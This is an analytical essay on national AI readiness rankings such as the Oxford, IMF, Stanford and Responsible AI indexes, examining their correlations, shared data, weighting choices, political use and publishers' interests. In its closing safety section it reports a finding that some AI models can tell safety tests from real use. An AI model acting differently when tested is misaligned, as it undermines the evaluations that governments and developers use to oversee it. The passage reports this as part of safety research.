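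The data are also out of date. Levy Yeyati labels his Oxford scores as 2023, but he has China in 23rd place, its rank in the 2024 edition. Both editions used the old three-pillar method. Stanford and the Global Center on AI Governance have since replaced the editions he used, and the changes were large. For example, the United States was 5th on the Responsible AI index in 2024 and is now between 21st and 34th. Every correlation in the table above that involves the Oxford, Stanford or Responsible AI measures is therefore based on at least one superseded edition.

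The Inter-American Development Bank published a revised version, Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI?* on 24 March 2026. It still covers seven indexes and gives the same averages of 33% and 47%, which suggests that Levy Yeyati did not recalculate them with the newer Oxford and Stanford editions. His other figures here come from the November 2025 paper.

#### Does the Responsible AI index stand apart?

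Levy Yeyati's most doubtful claim is that the Responsible AI index "barely correlates with the others". His own appendix points the other way. It breaks the indexes into components and correlates those that cover similar subjects:

| Responsible AI component (2024) | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI governance | Oxford, governance and ethics | 0.79 |
| Responsible AI governance | IMF, regulation and ethics | 0.78 |
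| Responsible AI governance | Tortoise, government strategy | 0.54 |
| Responsible AI capacities | Oxford, infrastructure | 0.82 |
| Responsible AI capacities | Stanford, infrastructure | 0.37 |
| Work by non-state actors | Oxford, human capital | 0.63 |
| Work by non-state actors | Stanford, education | 0.28 |

If the components of two indexes mostly rise together, their totals must too, so correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between the components are very hard to reconcile with almost no correlation between the totals. The appendix doesn't compare every pair of components, so a contradiction isn't certain, but an error in the overall figures seems more likely than real independence.

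The −0.44 correlation with Stanford is equally suspect. A negative correlation is plausible for some countries, since China and India score high on vibrancy and fairly low on responsible AI, while Estonia does the opposite. But the United States, which has by far the most extreme score in the Stanford data, was also near the top of the 2024 Responsible AI index, and this pulls the correlation upwards. Both Stanford components in the appendix's comparisons correlate positively with the Responsible AI index.

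The newest editions can be partly compared using the 2026 Responsible AI index scores that are public for Jordan and the 24 countries the Global Center on AI Governance lists as regional leaders. Across those 25 countries, the correlation with Oxford's 2025 Governance score is 0.45, or 0.55 without the Kyrgyz Republic. The countries are far from a random sample, and leaving out most low scorers probably weakens the correlation, but the two measures of governance still clearly overlap.

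### Income and shared data

The Oxford and IMF indexes have a correlation of 0.93. They may agree this closely because both measure readiness well, or because both mainly reflect how rich countries are or reuse the same statistics.

Levy Yeyati's regressions estimate how a country's score changes, on average, with its income per person and with whether it is in Latin America or the Caribbean.

| Index | Extra points when income doubles | Variation explained by income and region |
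|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI (2024) | 5.6 | 36% |
| Oxford (old method) | 4.9 | 39% |
| IMF (2023) | 4.7 | 43% |
| Tortoise (2024) | 2.6 | 18% |
| Stanford (2024 version) | 1.0, not statistically significant | 3% |

Suppose income and region were all that the Oxford and IMF indexes had in common. Their correlation would then be about √(0.39 × 0.43), or 0.41. Statisticians can also estimate how closely the indexes would agree among countries with the same income and region:

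(0.93 − 0.41) / √((1 − 0.39) × (1 − 0.43)) ≈ 0.88

On Levy Yeyati's figures, income explains surprisingly little of the agreement, but the true share may be larger. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) gives average IMF scores that fall steeply with income, from 0.68 for advanced economies to 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. If the regressions understate the effect of income, the 0.88 is too high.

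By the same calculation, income and region alone would produce a correlation of about 0.38 between the Responsible AI index and the Oxford index. This is another reason to doubt that the Responsible AI index is distinct from the other rankings.

Shared data probably explain more of the agreement. The 2023 Oxford index and the IMF index both use research spending, science graduates, phone subscriptions and internet access. They also draw on the same publishers, especially the United Nations and the World Bank. The two indexes agree most closely on infrastructure, where they rely most on general statistics. Their infrastructure components correlate at 0.92, compared with 0.78 for human capital and 0.75 for innovation. Levy Yeyati does not recalculate both indexes without the common inputs, which would be necessary to find out how much of the overall 0.93 correlation they explain.

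Two indexes can both reflect the general quality of a country's institutions even when their inputs differ. The IMF's Regulation and Ethics dimension has no input about AI, yet it correlates with the governance components of Oxford's index (0.85) and the Responsible AI index (0.78). Countries with effective, accountable governments tend both to write AI rules and to get high ratings from expert assessors. The agreement between the three governance measures is therefore weaker evidence about AI policy than it appears.

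A post on the World Bank's development blog places more emphasis on the same dimension, regulation and ethics. It compares countries' IMF scores with what the complexity of their economies would predict, and finds that this dimension is the main difference between the countries that beat the prediction and the rest. But the dimension makes up a quarter of the IMF score, so countries that do unusually well on it will tend to beat the prediction because of how the score is calculated.

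### What changing the weights does

Researchers in Brazil tested how much the choice of weights affects countries' ranks, using an earlier, 62-country edition of the Tortoise index. Tortoise gave talent, research and commercial activity a weight of 5 each, infrastructure and development 3 each, the operating environment 2 and government strategy 1. The researchers kept the scores, repeatedly drew random weights, and counted how often each country held each rank.

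The United States came first in 94% of the draws and second in nearly all the rest, and China was reliably second. The order below them varied much more. The United Kingdom, third in the published ranking, came third in under 7% of the draws and fourth in 46%. Israel came third most often, but in only 24% of the draws.

Completely random weights are a harsh test because some draws give government strategy more weight than everything else combined. The researchers therefore repeated the test, keeping Tortoise's order of importance and varying only the sizes of the weights. The United States and China came first and second in every draw, and the United Kingdom came third in 63%. Singapore, which Tortoise had ranked sixth, came fourth in 76% of the draws, while Canada, which Tortoise had ranked fourth, kept that place in only 7%. Even people who agree with Tortoise about what matters most could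 reasonably have published a different order.

An alternative formula gives less credit for doing well in two areas that tend to go together, such as talent and commercial activity, because a plain weighted average can reward the same strength twice. Under this formula, Singapore rose from sixth to third.

Changing the weights of the six pillars in the 2025 Oxford index could reverse some rankings but not others. India beats Singapore on only one pillar, Policy Capacity, by 96 to 85. If the other five pillars shared the remaining weight equally, Policy Capacity would need more than 54% of the total to put India ahead. The Kyrgyz Republic scores below both Singapore and China on all six pillars, so no choice of weights could lift it above either of them. Its lead over both on the Responsible AI index must therefore come from different questions or different evidence.

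## What the rankings can and cannot show in governance debates

People use AI rankings to argue that a country governs AI well, that its government should aim for a higher rank, or that poorer countries are behind. The rankings provide some evidence for each claim, but usually less than the people citing them think.

### "This country governs AI well"

Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom all score the maximum of 100 for Policy Capacity in the 2025 Oxford index. This pillar measures whether a government has a clear policy, resources for it and international cooperation. ITWeb Africa's *Egypt tops Africa in AI readiness as strategy turns to action* interprets Egypt's score more broadly, as a sign of strong policymaking and institutional readiness. However, a government can meet all three criteria and still not carry out its plans. Türkiye scores 77.00 on this pillar, although Iida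 and colleagues note that commitments in its national strategy remain unfulfilled several years later.

| Oxford index, 2025 (corrected) | Policy Capacity | Governance | Resilience | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 100.00 | 92.27 | 83.30 | 3 |
| Australia | 100.00 | 79.04 | 82.94 | 9 |
| Serbia | 100.00 | 78.64 | 44.42 | 40 |
| Egypt | 100.00 | 67.50 | 61.14 | 52 |
| Switzerland | 39.00 | 89.20 | 59.84 | 26 |

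The Governance pillar is closer to what most people mean by governing AI well. Egypt scores almost 25 points below the United Kingdom on this pillar. Switzerland has a very low Policy Capacity score, but its Governance score is higher than those of three of the four countries with 100 on Policy Capacity.

Even that pillar depends heavily on written rules, so the Responsible AI index's separate evidence on implementation is useful. For the 2026 edition, the Global Center on AI Governance reports such evidence in 55% of cases with an active framework, and in 45% of those in the Global South. A case is one country's framework on one topic, so a country with rules on both children's rights and labour protection counts twice. In the Global South, 78% of frameworks are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

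In Africa the experts found evidence of implementation for about 66% of frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Part of that difference may arise because a public training course is easier for experts to find than a regulator's private warning to a ministry. The true rate of implementation could therefore be higher than 55%, though evidence that a programme exists doesn't show that it works.

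The findings on governments' own use of AI are the least favourable. Some 58% of countries have a framework on transparency, but only 18% require disclosure of the AI systems that government uses. The experts found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries. Where governments don't have to disclose their systems, misuse is exposed mostly by journalists, courts and campaigners, who have the least freedom in the most repressive states. So 35 is probably an undercount, and a country's absence from the list is only weak evidence that its government doesn't misuse AI.

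A survey of governments supports the same conclusion. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* reports that all 36 countries with data have at least one safeguard for government AI, but only 14 require a risk assessment before a system goes into use, 11 audit systems afterwards, and 6 keep an open register of algorithms. Governments supplied these answers themselves and had good reason to present their practice favourably, which makes the low numbers more believable. Germany and the United States did not take part. A register that outsiders can inspect would be better evidence of good governance than a score of 100 for policy.

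### "A higher rank should be a policy goal"

Several governments publicised their 2025 Oxford ranks within days of release, so they quoted the December results that Oxford Insights later withdrew. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally* reports the Kazakh AI ministry's announcement of a 16-place rise to 60th, a rank later corrected to 58th. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) says the Saudi state news agency presented the country's first place in the Middle East and North Africa as a sign of rapid progress. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* reports that Egypt's communications ministry compared the country's score of 57.5 with its 55.6 in 2024. Oxford Insights replaced its method between those editions, so the 1.9-point difference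 has no clear meaning.

Saudi Arabia uses rankings for more than publicity. Levy Yeyati quotes its national strategy for data and AI as aiming for a place among the "top 15 countries globally in AI", but the target as quoted doesn't specify an index. Saudi Arabia is 15th in the corrected Oxford table and outside the top 15 on the Responsible AI index, so whether it has met the target depends on which index it chooses.

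Levy Yeyati argues that such goals distort policy. Scores affect a country's reputation and its ability to attract money, so governments put effort into whatever raises their scores. They "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies, chasing patents and setting up showcase institutions, which leaves less effort for work that no index measures.

New Zealand had an incentive to publish an AI strategy, because doing so could have raised its rank by 24 places under the 2023 method. It has since published one, which Iida and colleagues describe as built on "going for growth". By then it was the only OECD member without a strategy, which may have been reason enough. Publication alone doesn't show whether a government wanted a better rank or a plan for AI, since either aim will often lead it to publish a strategy.

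Most of Levy Yeyati's examples have this problem. The Saudi target is documented, but its effect on spending is not. He writes at one point that the United Arab Emirates hired talent to climb the innovation tables, but elsewhere says this was only one of its reasons. He also suggests that good scores on preparedness indexes reinforced the European Union's ambition to regulate AI. But the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the IMF index describes conditions in 2023, so the ambition came first. His most direct evidence of index-chasing, which he calls anecdotal, is that some Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, with almost no budget to carry them out.

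Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that national strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. This fits Levy Yeyati's argument, but also the simpler explanation that latecomers are catching up on a subject that has become important. A better test would compare policies that differ only in whether an index counts them. If governments adopted the counted ones sooner and then neglected to fund them, the case for distortion would be much stronger.

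Erkkilä (2023) argues more broadly in *Global indicators and AI policy* that indexes are not neutral because they "carry policy prescriptions". By choosing what to measure, a publisher also defines the problem and implies a solution. Erkkilä traced the data sources of seven indexes, including Oxford's and Tortoise's, and compared their concepts. New publishers gain credibility by resembling established ones and save effort by reusing their data. As a result, measures of AI inherit the older rankings' emphasis on economic competitiveness and competition for talent, and leave less room for ethics and regulation.

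There is good evidence about what the indexes measure. Three established rankings of competitiveness, innovation and talent took 87% of their data from the same ten organizations. In the Oxford edition that Erkkilä examined, only three of 42 indicators were specific to AI, and the IMF index has an even smaller share, with one of 29. But Erkkilä's data do not show that any government changed its policy because of the rankings. The indexes have also broadened since that study. The Responsible AI index puts human rights first, and the 2025 Oxford index has separate pillars for governance and resilience. These measures also imply what governments should do, and Iida and colleagues openly call their framework normative.

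Defenders of rankings can reply that pressure is useful when it exposes real gaps. Cruz used the Oxford pillar scores to report that the Philippines was weak on infrastructure and resilience, which gave readers more to act on than the overall rank. After the January correction, only the infrastructure finding holds. The country ranks 67th on infrastructure, well below its overall rank of 43rd, but 45th on resilience, close to its overall rank.

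Kazakhstan's reforms also go beyond producing documents to satisfy an index. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* reports that in 2025 the country passed its first comprehensive AI law and created a ministry for AI. If the law protects people, it is useful whatever the government's motive. But the evidence that the ranking prompted these reforms is no stronger than the evidence that rankings prompted empty strategies elsewhere. Both sides of the debate assume that rankings influence governments, but nobody has measured that influence.

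A rank is a poor goal even if that influence turns out to be harmless, because it depends on what other countries do and on the publisher's method. A change of method can move a country many places. Kazakhstan would learn more from the gap between its scores of 88.00 for Policy Capacity and 37.38 for Resilience than from its rank. A government could then set a target for a specific improvement, such as a date by which every ministry will have published its AI systems.

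### "Poorer countries are behind"

Countries in the Global South score lower on average. On the Responsible AI index, the Global North averages 55 points and the Global South 27. On the Oxford index, Western Europe averages 64.42 and Sub-Saharan Africa 29.12. But these averages don't show whether a particular government is using its resources poorly.

Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper, tries to answer that by comparing each country's IMF score with the score its economy would predict. The predictor is economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. Mandon fits a straight line to the data, giving populous countries more weight:

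IMF score = a + b × economic complexity + residual

The residual is the distance between a country's actual score and the line. Mandon predicts scores for high-income countries from a line fitted to all 125 countries, for upper-middle-income countries from a line fitted to 69 middle-income countries, and for the rest from a line fitted to 43 low- and lower-middle-income countries. To count as an "overperformer", a country must score above its group's line and above a threshold of 0.7 for high-income countries, 0.5 for upper-middle-income countries, or 0.4 for the rest. For example, a poor country with a predicted score of 0.36 and an actual score of 0.43 qualifies, but one with a predicted score of 0.30 and an actual score of 0.38 does not, even though it exceeds its prediction by more. The method therefore leaves out some of the poorest countries that do better than predicted.

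With the population weights, complexity accounts for 70% of the variation in IMF scores across all 125 countries and also among the 43 poorer ones, but only 45% among the 69 middle-income countries. Mandon finds 24 overperformers, including Singapore and Denmark but also Ghana, India, Viet Nam and Rwanda, the only low-income country on the list. The United States isn't on it because its score, though high, is about what the complexity of its economy predicts. Kenya and the Philippines score fairly well for their income group but lower than their complexity predicts.

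The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Mandon's summary for policymakers, treats the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted scores) as signs of deliberate policy. They could have many other causes. Kazakhstan exports mostly oil, gas and minerals, which makes its economy look simple and lowers its predicted score, but oil money can pay for broadband, which could raise its actual score. Mandon's analysis of 67 possible influences also links higher IMF scores to life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960, none of which a present government chose.

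The summary also credits Ghana and Rwanda with setting up Responsible AI Offices. These may be good policy, but they can't directly explain the scores, because the IMF index has no input that would record them. Neither of its two regulation inputs concerns AI. Having an office also doesn't guarantee that a state behaves responsibly, since the Global Center reports documented cases of unacceptable-risk AI in Ghana.

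Mandon's most useful suggestion, which depends on none of these causal claims, is that a country ranked 80th can learn more from a higher-scoring country with a similar economy than from Singapore. It would still have to find out what the other country did. According to the summary, countries should not copy whole models, because Singapore's approach rests on decades of trust between government and industry, and China's on central planning.

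Levy Yeyati instead objects that the indexes miss much of what poorer countries do, including services such as Kenya's mobile money, work in the informal economy, and policies that governments document only in Spanish or Portuguese. He adds that indexes weighted towards patents and research papers undervalue strengths such as Uruguay's digital public services.

It is uncertain how much of the gap this explains. Latin American and Caribbean countries score about 9 points lower on the Oxford index than other countries at the same income level, and 13 points lower on the 2024 Responsible AI index. Local experts collect the evidence for the Responsible AI index, so a language barrier can't easily explain the gap there. Levy Yeyati himself accepts that the region trails on every index, but he overstates the gap in places. He writes that the region reaches only 14% of the global benchmark for preparedness,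 but his own comparison gives it an average of 55 against 61 elsewhere.

His remedy is an adaptive index. Every country would share some basic measures, such as digital infrastructure and education, and then choose modules that match its goals, such as research or rural services. Each country would set its own weights after consulting business and the public, and would track its distance from its own targets. The index would not rank countries. He wants to keep the index separate from decisions about loans, so that governments have less reason to optimize for the score.

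The Inter-American Development Bank, with which Levy Yeyati is affiliated, has taken up the idea. Its *Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) is a $600,000 project, approved on 17 June 2026 and now being implemented. It aims to diagnose each country's AI sector in its own context and identify the market failures and coordination problems that hold it back.

Tailoring an index to each country makes countries hard to compare. If Uruguay measures itself on digital government and Brazil on research, and both score 70, the scores don't show which is ahead or whether either is doing well by outside standards. A government that picks its own modules and weights can also pick flattering ones. Levy Yeyati lists fragmentation among the risks and proposes publishing a conventional composite index alongside the tailored ones. That would preserve the comparison, but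 it would also bring back the league table he blames for distorting policy. A regional index is a possible compromise, since it applies the same measures to countries with more in common. Portulans Institute lists an existing one, the Latin American AI Index.

### The publishers' interests

Oxford Insights advises governments, and its chief executive writes in the 2025 report that it supports many of them in their work on AI. It therefore has a conflict of interest when it scores possible clients, even if it never acts on it. Its advisory council includes a director of AI Singapore and an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme. There is no sign that their membership helped either country, and Singapore fell five places in 2025.

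Oxford Insights invites governments to submit evidence for the next edition. This should help it find policies that a small research team would miss, especially those published in less widely read languages. But it may also favour governments that have staff to spare and those that care most about their rank.

The Global Center on AI Governance calls its index, which is meant to advance human rights in AI, a "research and advocacy initiative". The centre prefers binding rules, and this affects what the index counts as progress. A reader who thinks voluntary standards work better could accept all its evidence and still reject its ranking. The centre names its funders, who include Canada's International Development Research Centre, the Canadian government, the British foreign ministry and a Latin American development bank. Canada and the United Kingdom thus help fund an index that scores them,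 though the United Kingdom fell from 4th in 2024 to 7th in 2026, and there is no obvious sign that its funding improved its rank.

The two publishers have shared a backer, a Canadian research centre. It commissioned Oxford's 2019 index, as Miller and Stirling (2019) acknowledge in *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*.

Mandon chose the IMF index over Oxford's partly because a multilateral institution faces more scrutiny than a private firm. That is a fair reason to trust the IMF's procedures, but it doesn't make the index's 28 general inputs a better measure of AI. A ranking is safest to rely on, whoever publishes it, when readers can check the indicators and the evidence behind a country's score.

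### The safety of advanced AI

Oxford's Resilience pillar, which includes preparation for new security risks, comes closest to covering the dangers of the most capable AI systems. In discussing the Pacific, Iida and colleagues cite the AI safety institutes of Australia and New Zealand and their membership of an international network of such institutes. Membership is a sign of attention to the subject, but readers can't tell from it how many skilled staff an institute has, whether companies give it access to their models before release, or whether anyone acts on its findings.

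Because the pillar also covers AI's wider effects, a country can do well on it for reasons unrelated to advanced systems. Denmark leads with 90.01, and Kenya, with 70.74, is ahead of Finland and Israel. Without the separate indicator scores, no one can tell how much of each total concerns safety.

The Responsible AI index has a dimension called Trust and Safety. The Global Center reports that safety and security is among the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, but criticizes much of the work for treating safety as a technical problem and neglecting harm to people. Only 49 of the 135 countries have frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. These harms are serious, but they differ from the loss of control or large-scale misuse that concern many researchers of advanced AI.

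Stanford's annual report covers AI incidents and tests of models' reliability, but gives no country score. Stanford HAI warns of "persistent gaps in measurement". *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, but having a policy is not evidence that a business, or a government, follows it. The IMF index does not measure the safety of AI systems.

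The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 30 countries backed, is a better source on these dangers. Fattahi (2026), in a summary with the same title, highlights its findings that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse, that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, and that some models could distinguish safety tests from real use. This last ability weakens the tests that governments and companies rely on.

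Countries are also the wrong unit for assessing much of this risk. The most advanced models come from a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, and people use those models everywhere. Denmark's government could prepare as well as any in the world and still depend on how a developer in California tests and secures its systems. California law now requires such developers to monitor and disclose risks, but a ranking of national governments may not capture a state law. To judge whether advanced AI is becoming safer, people need evidence about particular models, the companies that build them and the regulators with power over those companies.
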